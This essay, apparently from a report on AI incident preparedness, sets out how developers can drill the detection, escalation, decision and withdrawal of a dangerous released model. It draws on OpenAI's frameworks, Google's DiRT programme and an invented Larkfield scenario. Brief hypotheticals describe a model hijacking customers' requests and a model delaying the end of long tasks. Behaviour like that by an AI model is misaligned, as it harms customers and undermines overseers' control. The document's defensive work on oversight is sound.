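Some drills should use a false alarm, so that the right response is to leave the model running. If every drill contains a real danger, a team that withdraws the model at the first alarm will pass all of them. If the alarm is false in two out of four drills, that team will fail two, and the organisers can see that it wasn't weighing the evidence. False alarms also help because participants can't avoid knowing that someone arranged the drill, which will make them suspect that the danger in the scenario is real.

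Staff have good reason to impose small, reversible limits readily, because a needless restriction does far less harm than a missed catastrophe. This argument is much weaker for full withdrawal, which could break a hospital's software because a researcher made an arithmetic mistake. A company that keeps restricting models needlessly will also come under pressure to raise its thresholds for acting, and then it may miss a real emergency.

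When the right response is to leave the model running, the scenario should require a record of that decision. Otherwise, a team that examined a report and rejected it looks the same as a team that never opened the email, since the model stays up in both cases. The expected response might be that by 7 p.m. the safety officer has closed the report, written down why, and specified what new evidence would reopen it.

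### A worked example

Larkfield is an invented developer, and the events and figures in this example are also invented. Customers can use its model in a chat app or through an API, which connects the model to their own software and lets it work on one problem for hours. Larkfield's capability threshold for hacking is completing 50 of 100 test tasks, and the model completed 31 before release. Under the incident response plan, the safety officer on call can block single accounts, but only the chief executive "or a designee" can limit a feature for all users.

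The organisers doubt that last rule because nobody has ever used it and they can't find anyone who knows who the designee is. Their objective is for someone with authority to decide whether to limit the model, and to record the reasons, within six hours of the first report. The drill takes place on a Friday, and the chief executive has agreed not to answer her phone.

| Time | Inject | Part of the plan it tests |
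|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | Two university researchers email the general security address. They claim that a new prompting method raises the model's score to 58 tasks, and they plan to publish on Monday. | Intake: whether the report reaches the safety officer |
| 17:00 | The monitoring system flags a burst of hacking requests from one account, which belongs to a security firm with permission to run such tests. | Analysis: telling an incident from a harmless event |
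| 18:30 | An internal team has tried the method. The model completes 54 tasks in long runs through the API, but only 38 in the chat app. | Triggers: whether a replication that half succeeds starts a response |
| 19:15 | A second team objects that solutions to nine of the 54 completed tasks were already online. Without those nine tasks the score is 45 out of 91, just under half. | Settling a technical dispute |
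| 20:00 | An account manager writes that a large pharmacy chain uses long API runs every night to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations. It needs two hours to switch to its backup. | Choosing a deployment correction and warning customers |
| 20:30 | The chief executive's phone goes to voicemail. Her assistant believes she is on a flight until morning. | Passing authority to the designee |
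| 21:30 | Somebody posts a rough description of the method on a public forum. | Reviewing a decision when the evidence changes |

In the ground truth, the method works and the second team is also right about the nine tasks. With about 100 tasks, chance alone can move a score by five points or more, so 54% and 49.5% are practically the same result. A model just under the threshold is also hardly safer than one just above it. Staff could easily spend the evening arguing about which side the model is on, so the most useful person in the room may be the one who points out how little the answer matters and asks what the developer would lose by temporarily limiting long runs.

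The 20:30 inject depends on somebody trying to call the chief executive. If nobody has tried by then, an observer records this and an organiser playing her assistant rings the safety officer to mention the flight.

Before the drill, the organisers write down what they would count as a good response:

- By 17:00 the safety officer has the researchers' email, has preserved the relevant logs and has asked the researchers to delay publication.
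- Staff close the 17:00 alert within half an hour, after checking the security firm's permission rather than assuming it.
- By 22:00 somebody who has authority under the plan has made a decision.
- The written record includes the second team's objection and the hour at which staff will look at the question again.
- The pharmacy chain hears about any limit in time to switch to its backup.

Several decisions could meet these criteria. Staff might suspend long runs for everybody except customers whose use they have checked, which would keep the pharmacies going, or for everybody once the backup is running. Until the forum post, they could also defend leaving the model as it is overnight and monitoring it more closely. They would fail if they were still arguing at 22:00. They would also fail if an engineer without authority imposed a limit, even a sensible one, because the drill tests whether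 someone with authority makes the decision.

Somebody may well find an old memo naming the finance director as the designee, then discover that he has left the company. The drill will then have exposed a fault in the plan, regardless of what happens to the model in the scenario.

The organisers also prepare a second version, in which the right response is to leave the model alone. The first two injects are the same. At 18:30 the internal team reports that the researchers' scoring program counted some failed attempts as successes, and that the corrected score is 33. Staff should then tell the researchers and close the report. If the organisers toss a coin to choose the version, nobody can tell from the first two injects how the drill will end.

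### OpenAI's example from 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) contains an example that starts from a very similar discovery. In it, the Preparedness team finds a new, much more effective prompting technique. The team forecasts that the company's cybersecurity risk will reach "critical", the highest level, within six months, once a new model finishes training, and asks for the fast-track review.

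From there everything goes smoothly. The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive accept the evidence, and OpenAI halts work on the model until it has safeguards in place. The group consults the relevant teams about the safeguards, the chief executive approves them, and the board doesn't overrule him. Later evaluations show that the safeguards are sufficient, and an outside audit confirms it.

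OpenAI wrote this example to explain a procedure, and the case is easier to follow from one desk to the next because everyone agrees, but it would make a poor drill. The evidence is a forecast about an unfinished model, the kind of claim experts dispute, yet nobody in the example disputes it. No customer loses anything, because nobody outside the company is using the model. Six months is also ample time to reach the chief executive, even one who is travelling.

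| | OpenAI's example | Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the discovery | The company's own team | Outside researchers |
| Model | Still in training | Released, with customers depending on it |
| Evidence | A forecast that everybody accepts | A half-successful replication that a second team disputes |
| Time available | Up to six months | Six hours |
| Decision-maker | Available, and agrees | Out of reach |

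The 2023 framework has rules for disagreement, but the example never uses them. The group's chair makes any final decision the group needs. The company's leaders can decide without the group, so its members can't block a decision by prolonging the discussion. OpenAI could have turned the example into a drill with a few changes, such as a split in the group, a chair who doubts the forecast, and a chief executive's designee who doesn't know about the fast track.

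OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that, under the later version of the framework, the group can also recommend further evaluation. This will often be the right response to a half-successful replication, but it can also be a way to put off an unpleasant decision, and the meeting minutes can look identical in both cases. Larkfield's forum post at 21:30 is meant to distinguish them, because staff who had a reason to wait will know what the post changes.

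### Dangers that nobody has imagined

One objection to invented scenarios is that they cover only the dangers their writers have already thought of. OpenAI largely conceded this in 2023, when it proposed drills for "some of the foreseeable scenarios" and set up a separate process to look for "unknown unknowns".

Organisers can get a somewhat wider range of scenarios by borrowing from real incidents and by changing the scenario every time, as nuclear regulators require of power plants. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) suggests a more methodical source. STPA is an engineering method for working out how the control of a system could fail, and it produces "loss scenarios" that could be used in tabletop drills. An analysis that covers senior managers, regulators and suppliers of computing power, as well as the model, might turn up failures that engineers would not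 think of. But the analysts must first describe the system, and they will miss whatever they leave out of that description.

The better reply is that much of a response doesn't depend on what the danger is. Larkfield's designee would also have been missing after a theft of weights, or in a kind of emergency nobody has thought of yet. Betsy Soehren Jones, a consultant who runs drills for energy companies, told Hurley that one of her obstacles is a chief information officer stuck in a lift. That obstacle works in any scenario. So a drill about a danger that never arises can still show whether staff can reach a decision-maker at night, agree on who has authority, and warn customers in time.

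This reply seems right but incomplete, because some abilities are specific to certain dangers. A filter for biology questions won't help against a danger in another field. Recognizing a new kind of danger is a bigger problem, because it may match none of the plan's triggers, and then nobody starts the response.

A drill can partly test whether a company would recognise a danger it hadn't anticipated, if the organisers send in evidence that fits no existing category. Suppose three customers separately report that the model has started delaying the end of long tasks. Nobody has been harmed, no score has passed a threshold, and the behaviour could be a software bug. The organisers watch where the reports go. If the support desk passes them to engineering, and engineering sends them back as a billing question, the company has learned something about how it would handle such a danger.

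## Formats, from discussion to live operation

Organisers can use the same list of injects for a two-hour discussion or for a day-long live drill in which engineers cut off part of a real service. A live drill tests whether a switch works, which participants in a discussion can assume, but it costs far more and can itself cause an outage.

The names of the formats can mislead because organisations define them differently. In FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, a "drill" usually checks one function in one organisation, which is much narrower than what OpenAI meant by the word in 2023. NIST reserves "exercise" for rehearsals that don't touch operational systems, and calls work on those systems a "test". An outsider therefore learns little from a company's choice of word, and should ask which systems, if any, the staff operated.

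### Tabletop drills

In a tabletop drill, a facilitator describes the scenario and asks the participants what they would do, while a data collector takes notes. NIST expects the drill to last two to eight hours. It expects planning to take at least one month for a simple drill and three for a complex one. It recommends separate sessions for senior managers and operational staff at first, then a combined session once both groups have had practice. Without the combined session, engineers don't get to practice convincing an executive.

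Discussion-based drills are good at exposing disagreements. For example, a company can discover in an afternoon meeting that two managers each believe the other one informs the regulator.

A tabletop drill can't show whether the steps in a plan work, and its main danger is that it reassures participants anyway. In a tabletop version of the Larkfield drill, the designee would announce that he was suspending long runs, and the facilitator would go on to the next inject. In a real incident, he might find that his account had lost the necessary permission in a reorganisation. Discussion also hides how long each step takes. A participant can say "I'd call the cloud provider" in two seconds, but the call might take forty minutes.

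### The CISA tabletops of 2024

On 13 June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop drill with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts spent four hours at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, working through a cybersecurity incident that involved an AI-enabled system. Officials from other countries also took part, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

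The drill was mainly about communication between organisations. Clayton Romans, an associate director at CISA, told Axios that it explored how the government and companies can pass on information about threats. He told CyberScoop that it also involved "establishing the lexicon" with companies that were new to the field. Agreeing on terms is useful because even "AI incident" was ambiguous. Romans pointed out that it could mean danger to the AI system itself or to another system that an AI had created. If a company reports one and the agency prepares for the other, they'll lose time sorting out the confusion.

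If 50 people share one four-hour discussion, each gets an average of less than five minutes to speak. They could learn whom to call, but they could hardly test any one company's plan. CISA didn't disclose the scenario (Axios describes withholding it as standard practice), so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's staff had to decide anything about a released model.

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* records a second tabletop drill and a plan to use the lessons from both drills in a playbook for cooperation on AI security incidents. CISA published the playbook in January 2025. Writing down a drill's lessons is useful because many participants will have changed jobs within a few years. But this playbook covers cooperation between organisations, so each developer still has to write and rehearse its own procedure for restricting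 a model.

There seems to be no public record of a comparable joint drill between AI developers and a government in 2025 or 2026. Players in the RAND games from that period practised only the government's part of a response.

### Functional drills of one team or tool

In a functional drill, staff do their own jobs in real time while organisers play everyone else. The drill often begins with a telephone call that sets off the plan's notifications. Controllers send the injects from a separate room, where simulators play outsiders such as the police. NIST allots several hours to several days for the drill itself, and three to six months for planning.

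A developer could start functional drills with a single team. For example, an on-call analyst might receive an alert in a practice version of the monitoring system and have to pass it on, or a lawyer might have to write the first report to the EU and send it to a dummy address. *Disaster Planning*, by Robinson, Noonan and colleagues, draws on Google's approach to emergencies and suggests that an engineer should initially have about 15 minutes to work on an incident before escalating it. Everyone in a tabletop drill will agree to that rule, but an observer timing a functional drill can see whether an engineer who is nearly sure she has found the bug follows it.

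A drill does not test anything the organisers imitate. For example, an organiser playing the cloud provider will answer immediately and already understand the problem, which the real provider may not. The drill also takes people away from their work, so somebody else has to watch for real alerts. NIST makes the exercise director responsible for ending the drill immediately if a real emergency occurs.

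### Live drills on duplicate systems

Staff can also run the actual commands on a copy of the service. Tom Limoncelli, an engineer at Google, describes such a drill in a fictionalised sidebar to *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012), an article by Krishnan, the manager of Google's drills. A colleague asks him to restore a database from its backup onto a clone of his service. He finds the instructions at once, and a tabletop drill might well have ended there. Then he discovers that one of the commands now needs extra settings, and that the temporary storage is too small because the database has grown since the procedure was written. He completes the restore anyway, without any customer noticing, and his colleague files both faults for repair.

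The plan had gone out of date because the system had changed, not because anyone had made a mistake in it. A model's serving software also changes, so a developer's rollback procedure could easily do the same.

But a duplicate never fully matches the live system. Krishnan recommends an isolated copy, or sandbox, for tests that nobody has tried before, but warns that its configuration may differ significantly from the live system's. A copy of a model service also has no customers, so it won't show whether customers' software can cope with an older model. Running a full-size copy of a very large model uses chips that could be serving customers, which will tempt a company to build a smaller, less realistic one. An engineer could also type a command meant for the copy into the wrong window and run it on the production systems.

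### Google's drills on production systems

Google deliberately breaks its own live systems in a programme called Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT). O'Reilly's *Google DiRT* reports that the engineers who keep Google's services running founded the programme in 2006 and began with role-playing. By 2012, Krishnan described an annual companywide event lasting several days, in which the organisers also kept key experts and leaders from taking part. InfoQ (2025) still describes it as a yearly, multi-day event.

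Google built the programme up slowly. At first, teams tested only their own critical services, and the tests had to be safe and cause no disruption. Krishnan admits that some of these tests weren't very useful, but they got the teams involved. Later, the organisers took down the servers that manage the company's source code and found that several critical functions had no second copy. After staff fixed this, the organisers simulated an earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area by shutting down a data centre that housed many internal systems and disconnecting the headquarters in Mountain View.

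The earthquake exposed faults that would have been hard to find by talking:

- Some teams had escaped the outage by moving their services onto their own office workstations, and lost those too when the organisers disconnected the campus.
- The outage broke the systems that check people's identity, which locked most teams out of their workstations.
- Offices elsewhere had to take over the on-call work, but the change that would redirect alerts to them depended on a system that the outage had affected.
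- A system for tracking approvals switched to its backup successfully, but the people who gave the critical approvals were all in Mountain View, and only they could change the list of approvers.

Unable to work, the engineers all went to dinner at the same time and overwhelmed the company's cafés.

The approvals fault is probably the most relevant to an AI developer. As with Larkfield's missing designee, the technology worked, but the people with authority could not be reached.

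Some faults appeared only when staff ran another drill after fixing earlier ones. In the first drill, only one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found the plan, but the conference line could hold only 40. On another call, someone put the line on hold, and everyone had to listen to the hold music.

In a simulated power cut, staff at a Google data centre had to buy a large amount of diesel for the generators without the usual approvers at headquarters. Google had a documented procedure for emergency spending, but the staff didn't know where it was, so they found an employee who offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card.

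Technical staff from different parts of the company review every test in the programme, and each test needs a plan for reversing it. A command centre staffed largely by technical experts follows all the tests at once and steps in when one goes wrong. A team can exempt a service that it already knows can't survive a test, but Google counts the exemption as a failure. Teams can't exempt a service by claiming that it would pass. *Failure Is Not an Option* (2015), a blogger's notes from a workshop, lists further rules, including that real emergencies come first and that external users should feel no effect.

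Google hasn't always managed the last of these. Krishnan reports accidental outages and, in some cases, lost revenue. The programme also occupies hundreds of people for several days. If 300 people each spent three eight-hour days on it, that would take 7,200 hours, compared with roughly 200 for CISA's first tabletop drill, excluding planning.

Google's *Emergency Response* describes a test that caused an unintended outage. Engineers meant to block access to one database out of a hundred to find out what depended on it. Within minutes, people inside and outside the company couldn't reach important systems. The engineers stopped the test and tried to reverse the change, but the reversal failed because they had never tried it in a test environment. They restored access within an hour using a different method, which they had tested before. They also didn't follow the company's incident response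 process, which was only a few weeks old and unfamiliar to many staff. Google fixed the underlying software and now requires engineers to test the reversal before any drill on that scale.

This drill arguably caused the outage it was meant to prevent. Google says that the fault was there anyway, and that it's better to find it when the best engineers are watching than at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. That seems right here, since an ordinary maintenance error could have blocked the same database. But neither Krishnan nor Google compares the outages the drills prevented with those they caused, and both accounts come from the company that runs the programme. Drills on this scale also leave plenty undiscovered. Krishnan told Network Computing that after about six years of them, Hurricane Sandy "corrected a lot of our assumptions".

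### No-notice drills

A no-notice drill is one that participants aren't told about beforehand, and it can take any format. An organiser can run one at almost no cost by telephoning the safety officer at 3 a.m. and asking her to log in. Krishnan reports a more expensive example, in which Google took down several data-centre clusters, infrastructure hubs and offices without notice, and staff resolved most of the scenarios with little difficulty.

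If staff know the date of a drill, they'll reread the plan the night before and keep their phones on. If the drill is unannounced, the organisers can find out who is on holiday and whose password has expired. They shouldn't conclude too much from a single unanswered call, which may just be bad luck.

Organisers of a surprise drill keep the date secret, but they still have to mark every message as part of a drill. The drill may reach a team that is busy with a real incident, so someone who can see what else is going on needs the power to cancel it. If surprise drills are frequent, staff may start to assume that every alarm is a drill.

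A live drill is safest when the experts are at their desks, but that is also when the company learns least about how it would handle an incident on a Saturday night, when they may be away. Google partly addresses this by keeping key people out of the response while technical experts sit in the command centre. A developer could similarly bar its best infrastructure engineer from helping with the response and seat her beside the switch that ends the drill.

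### Live drills on a released model

A developer with a very large number of users can run live drills that are much smaller than a full shutdown.

| Live drill | What it shows | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke the credentials of test accounts on every service that offers the model | Whether a ban takes effect everywhere, and how quickly | The effect on real customers |
| Roll back a duplicate service | Whether the older version still starts and staff can follow the procedure | Full traffic and customers' software |
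| Withdraw the model from the company's own employees for an hour | How far the company's work depends on it | The effect on customers |
| Withdraw the model from 1% of traffic for ten minutes | Whether customers' software copes with a replacement | Whether the replacement can carry all the traffic |

A command meant to revoke ten test accounts could cut off every customer if the software mishandles an empty list. Google had a similar failure while testing the automation that retires old servers. A bug produced an empty list of machines, which the software treated as a list of all machines, and it sent every machine in that type of installation worldwide to have its disks wiped. Engineers should therefore first try the revocation command with an empty list on a duplicate of the system.

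Withdrawing the model from employees is worth drilling because engineers who use it to read logs and write fixes would lose it just when they have to manage its withdrawal. Google had a similar problem in an outage that began with a faulty configuration change, because much of its software for diagnosing faults was failing too. The backup tools worked, but the engineers needed more practice with them.

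The 1% drill is the only one in the table that involves real customers, but it may leave out important kinds of customer. Before that same outage, Google had tried the new feature on a small part of its systems and seen no problem, because the trial didn't include the rare combination of settings that later triggered the bug. A random 1% of traffic might similarly include no hospitals. The developer could instead choose the 1% to include every important kind of customer. Netflix's Failure Injection Testing, which InfoQ dates to 2014, gives engineers more precise control over a simulated failure by passing information about it through the company's systems. A developer could use a similar method to mark selected requests and send only those to an older model.

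Some customers, such as a pharmacy chain with no working backup, won't be able to take part safely. The developer should leave them out, but it could adopt Google's rule and record each one as a customer whose service would fail in a real withdrawal.

A company planning a live drill has to weigh the harm of interrupting users against the risk that an unused control will fail. Some invented figures illustrate the size of that harm. Suppose a model answers 100 million requests an hour. Withdrawing it from 1% of traffic for ten minutes affects about 167,000 requests. A 1% chance that the drill goes wrong and takes the whole service down for an hour adds an average loss of one million requests. Together these equal about 42 seconds of total outage. Most of the expected harm comes from the chance that the drill goes wrong, so the company should worry less about the exact share of traffic than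 about whether it can stop the drill.

Suppose the company has a 10% chance each year of needing to withdraw the model urgently, and an untried control has a 30% chance of failing and delaying the withdrawal by six hours. If a yearly drill reduces that 30% to 10%, it cuts the time a dangerous model stays in use by an average of 0.1 × 0.2 × 6 = 0.12 hours a year, or about seven minutes. A company that withdraws a model has judged that an hour with the model running is worse than an hour without it. By that judgment, saving seven minutes is worth 42 seconds of outage.

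Whether the drill is worthwhile depends heavily on the chance that it gets out of control. With these figures, it stops being worthwhile when that chance reaches about 12%, which is not implausible for a company that has never tested its rollback on a duplicate system.

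## What a drill must test, from first signal to withdrawal

A drill in any format should test every step of the response: someone notices the evidence, a report reaches the right people, they assess it, someone with authority decides what to do, engineers carry out the decision, staff notify outsiders, and the company later restores the model. A tabletop drill can easily stop when an executive says "take it down", which leaves the last three steps untested.

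Nobody seems to have published counts of how often each link fails, so the table lists the faults that look most likely from company documents and accounts of Google's drills.

| Link | Question for the drill | Likely fault | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Would anyone spot the signal without a hint? | It is one alert among thousands | Time until somebody treats the signal as a possible incident |
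| Reporting | Does the report reach someone who can act on it, day or night? | It sits in a shared inbox | Number of handovers, and the time each one took |
| Judging | Can staff estimate the danger before they are sure? | They keep testing until everyone agrees | Time until the first written estimate |
| Deciding | Does someone who has the authority use it? | Everyone waits for the chief executive | Time until a recorded decision, and who made it |
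| Acting | Does the restriction take effect everywhere? | A copy or a running agent survives | Time until the last copy stops answering |
| Telling outsiders | Do customers hear in time to switch to a backup? | Staff treat a sent email as a warning received | Time until critical customers confirm |
| Restoring | What must be true before the model returns? | It returns because customers are angry | The test results behind the approval |

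### How long the response takes

The response time is the sum of the delays on the path to containment, which usually means the first five links. Engineers can restrict a model before most customers have heard about it, so telling outsiders adds to the total only if the company waits for them. If harmful uses happen at a rate r, then roughly:

response time = noticing + reporting + judging + deciding + acting

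exposure = r × response time

Suppose attackers get dangerous help from a model four times an hour. Staff take six hours to notice, two to report it, five to judge how serious it is, three to decide what to do and half an hour to act. Over those 16.5 hours, attackers get help 66 times. An off switch that worked instantly would prevent only two of those uses, whereas noticing in half the time would prevent twelve. Engineers may still prefer to work on the switch, because it is the part they control.

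When links overlap, as when engineers prepare the rollback while the experts are still arguing, only the longest delay adds to the total.

The rate can also change during the response. If somebody posts the attackers' method on a public forum after ten hours and the rate rises to 40 an hour, the exposure becomes 300. Staff can lower the rate too. If they imposed a temporary limit that stops three quarters of the harmful use as soon as the report arrives in the eighth hour, they would cut the exposure from the original 66 to about 41, even if everything else took as long. The plan would have to let the safety officer impose that limit before anyone has finished judging the report.

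### How often the response works

If each of the five links works 90% of the time, and they fail independently, the whole response works about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). To reach 90% overall, each link would have to work about 98% of the time. This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic because people can try again. An analyst who gets no answer will usually call someone else.

The links may also fail together, because they often rely on the same systems. On 11 December 2024, a new OpenAI service that collected measurements overwhelmed the software that manages the company's other programs. ChatGPT, the API and the video service Sora were degraded or unavailable for more than four hours, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage*. If a response team needed that software to read logs and impose restrictions, a similar outage could break several links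 at once.

Such connections can be hard to see beforehand. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty code change to a cluster that mainly handled low-priority work. The cluster also managed some of the computers serving customers, so the fault disrupted a model's API for about 20 minutes and ChatGPT's search for about 35.

Shared causes of failure can raise or lower the 59%. If the five links always failed together, the whole response would work 90% of the time, and if their failures never coincided, it would work only 50% of the time. Shared causes are a bigger danger to backups. If two people can each authorise a withdrawal, and each answers the phone nine times in ten, the company can reach at least one of them 99% of the time. But if they are on the same flight, having the second person doesn't help. Organisers can look for what the backups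 have in common and remove it during the drill, for example by banning the company's chat system.

One drill gives little evidence of whether a step in the response works 90% or 60% of the time. But some steps are easy to test repeatedly. Fifty night-time calls to the duty officers, for example, would usually give a success rate within about eight percentage points of the true rate.

### Noticing and judging the evidence

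Many drills will start the clock when an organiser hands someone the first inject, so they leave out the time it takes to notice an incident. To measure that delay, organisers can plant a signal in the normal stream of alerts, perhaps by sending suspicious requests from a test account. They can put the drill label inside the record, so that an analyst sees it only after opening the alert.

Realistic numbers can expose faults in the alarm. O'Brien and colleagues invent an incident in which a model hijacks customers' requests, and an automatic alarm goes off when users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. About 15% of answers are wrong in the first hour, but users see only a tenth of those, or 1.5% of all answers, because the rest go to other software. If the alarm measures complaints as a share of all answers, and there are few other complaints, it won't go off until about 30% of answers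 are wrong, and then only if every user who sees a wrong answer complains.

A patient attacker may never cause a spike. O'Brien and colleagues point out that attackers can spread their actions over such a long period that defenders don't connect them. Organisers could simulate this by planting three weak signals over a fortnight, for different analysts to find, and recording whether anyone connects them. The analysts will also have their normal work to do, and too much data contributes to burnout and high turnover in security teams. More monitoring takes more computing power, too. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

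Once the report reaches the experts, organisers should ask each one to write down a probability before the discussion starts. Otherwise the most senior person tends to speak first, and the company never learns that, for example, two of six experts disagreed.

### Who may withdraw the model

At OpenAI, an absent chief executive need not be a serious problem, provided that staff can reach the designee.

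An objection from the chief executive is harder to deal with. The Safety Advisory Group can't overrule it, and the company's leaders appoint the group's members and chair. The board can reverse the decision, but first it has to hear about it. In the 2023 version of its framework, OpenAI promised to give the board appropriate documents without being asked. In the 2025 version, OpenAI gives a board committee "visibility into processes" and the right to demand reports. This right may not help much during an overnight incident if no director knows there is a reason to use it.

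At least one drill should therefore have the chief executive refuse. The organisers can agree this with her beforehand and tell nobody else. They then note whether the group's chair contacts a director, what evidence he sends, and how long it takes to get enough directors on a call to reverse her decision. People who won't contradict her in a drill are unlikely to do so in an emergency.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework gives the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversight of systemic risk for EU purposes. Organisers could have the Irish directors ask for a withdrawal in Europe after the chief executive has refused one everywhere. The published framework doesn't settle who would prevail.

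Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy didn't specify what would happen if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer disagreed about interim measures. The officer received staff reports of breaches and had to tell the board promptly about any that posed a material risk. The check on the chief executive therefore depended largely on one colleague's willingness to use it, which a drill could test.

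Requiring two people to agree also makes a response slower and less reliable. If each is independently available 90% of the time, both are available only 81% of the time. This is a good reason to let either person stop a model but require both to restart it.

O'Brien and colleagues describe a similar process in the COVID-19 vaccine trials. When a participant fell ill, either the company or an independent safety board could pause the trial. To restart it, the safety board had to investigate and make a recommendation, which regulators then reviewed. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this process can be cumbersome. Amazon lets much more junior people, its customer support agents, pull a product from distribution after reports of defects.

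Letting more people withdraw the model makes mistaken withdrawals more likely. If ten people can withdraw it, and each has a 1% chance per year of doing so needlessly, the company should expect about one needless withdrawal a decade. It seems safer to keep the model down until a named person reverses the decision in writing than to have withdrawals by junior staff expire after twelve hours unless someone senior confirms them. Expiry would limit the damage from a mistake, but it would also restore a dangerous model whenever nobody senior responded in time.

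### How much evidence is enough

Withdrawing a model has a cost, C, even if the danger turns out to be imaginary. If the danger is real, withdrawal averts some harm, H. When the probability of danger is p, withdrawal averts p × H on average, so it's worthwhile when p × H is greater than C, or:

p > C / H

Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, is considering withdrawing its model for a day. This would cost $60 million in refunds, lost business and harm to customers. If the new hacking method works, there is a 1 in 50 chance that somebody will use it that day in an attack that does $20 billion of damage, so withdrawing the model would prevent $400 million of damage on average. Larkfield should therefore withdraw the model if the probability that the method works is above 60 / 400 = 15%. With the invented figures used earlier for outside reports, a successful quick replication left a 31%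 chance that the report was correct, which is high enough to justify withdrawal.

But the rule compares withdrawal only with doing nothing. Suppose Larkfield could instead suspend long runs, which would cost $2 million and avert 80% of the harm, or $320 million. That is worth doing if the probability is above about 0.6%. Going from there to full withdrawal would cost another $58 million and avert the remaining $80 million, so it is worth doing only if the probability is above 72.5%. At 31%, Larkfield should suspend long runs and leave the rest of the service running.

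Staff in a drill should compare all available corrections, starting with the mildest. This fits both versions of OpenAI's framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group should recommend measures that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. In 2023 OpenAI also described pausing development or deployment as "the last resort (but potentially necessary)".

Experts will dispute the estimates, especially H. If the chance of an attack that day is 1 in 500 rather than 1 in 50, the average harm averted by full withdrawal falls to $40 million, and Larkfield should not withdraw the model for a day even if it's certain the method works. If the chance is 1 in 10, the threshold falls to 3%. Reasonable experts could easily disagree by this much, because there have been few comparable attacks and nobody can be sure what the attackers would have managed without the model.

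The sales director's estimate of lost revenue also tends to sound more convincing in a meeting than the safety officer's estimate of harm, because it is more precise. The sales director can probably estimate the loss to the nearest million, whereas the safety officer may not know the harm to within a factor of ten. The company and its customers bear most of C, and strangers bear most of H. If Larkfield counted only the harm it expected to pay for in damages, roughly a tenth of the total, its threshold for full withdrawal would rise from 15% to 150%.

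The rule is still useful because it can show which disagreements don't affect the decision. If one expert puts the probability at 10% and another at 40%, both should support suspending long runs, and they can finish the argument afterwards. It would also help to discuss C and H in advance and write down a range for each, so that staff only have to estimate p in an emergency.

A drill could also test whether staff require proof of danger before they restrict a model. OpenAI reports in its Frontier Governance Framework that it has treated models as crossing a capability threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework makes a weaker commitment for safeguards that seem to be failing. On reasonable evidence of a failure, the company will validate the information and review whether the safeguards are sufficient, but it doesn't promise to restrict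 the model in the meantime. Organisers could include evidence that nobody can confirm or refute by the deadline, then see whether staff keep the model running or restrict it because nobody has shown that it's safe.

When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it documents the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which its justification for doing so may no longer hold. The drill's organisers could submit a report that one of those conditions has occurred and check whether anyone remembers that OpenAI had documented it.

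### Putting commercial pressure into a drill

OpenAI has made some commercially difficult decisions on safety grounds. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company announced a delay to GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, and that its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* had cited "preliminary evidence" about another model, Astra, to explain why the company was strengthening its safeguards. OpenAI has also suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models. The company says that the pause hurt its competitive position and that it didn't know whether other developers applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας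 για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

These cases are evidence that safety concerns can prevail at OpenAI. But they involved either training or models that weren't yet on general sale, and a company willing to delay a launch might still hesitate to withdraw a model customers depend on.

To put that pressure into a drill, organisers can use real material:

- The finance department prices the withdrawal from actual contracts, including uptime guarantees and refunds. If nobody can produce a figure within an hour, the company has found a fault.
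- The actual sales director attends, and the organisers ask him to argue as hard as he can for keeping the model up.
- The drill takes place in the week of a launch or at the end of a quarter, when the people involved really are worried about revenue.
- Halfway through, staff learn that a rival is offering the same dangerous ability without comparable safeguards.

The last of these would test a clause in OpenAI's 2025 framework. If another developer releases such a model, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, but it must first rigorously confirm the facts. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Someone under pressure could easily remember that OpenAI may adjust its safeguards but forget the conditions, so an observer should note which conditions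 people mention.

Brave decisions are easy to make in a tabletop drill because everyone knows they won't cost the company any money, however realistic the material. One possible check is to ask the chief executive afterwards to sign a standing authorisation on the same terms as her decision. If she withdrew the model, for instance, the authorisation could allow the safety officer to withdraw it whenever the evidence is as strong as it was in the scenario. If she won't sign, the company should not rely much on her decision in the drill.

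A company can also reduce the pressure. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that service contracts should make exceptions for safety emergencies, so that the company doesn't restore a dangerous model to meet an uptime guarantee. They also raise the possibility of a mutual insurance club, like those in shipping, in which developers would pool some of the losses from a withdrawal. The club would need rules to prevent free riding, and generous payouts could presumably make developers less careful before release.

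### Making the withdrawal take effect

After the company decides to restrict the model, someone should check from outside that the restriction works. In the invented hijacking incident, about 15% of the essential users' requests still get unrelated answers after the automatic cut-off. In another incident in O'Brien and colleagues' report, the company considers keeping its approved customers connected, then realises that the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. An organiser with an approved test account can repeat the dangerous request after each restriction and record whether it still succeeds.

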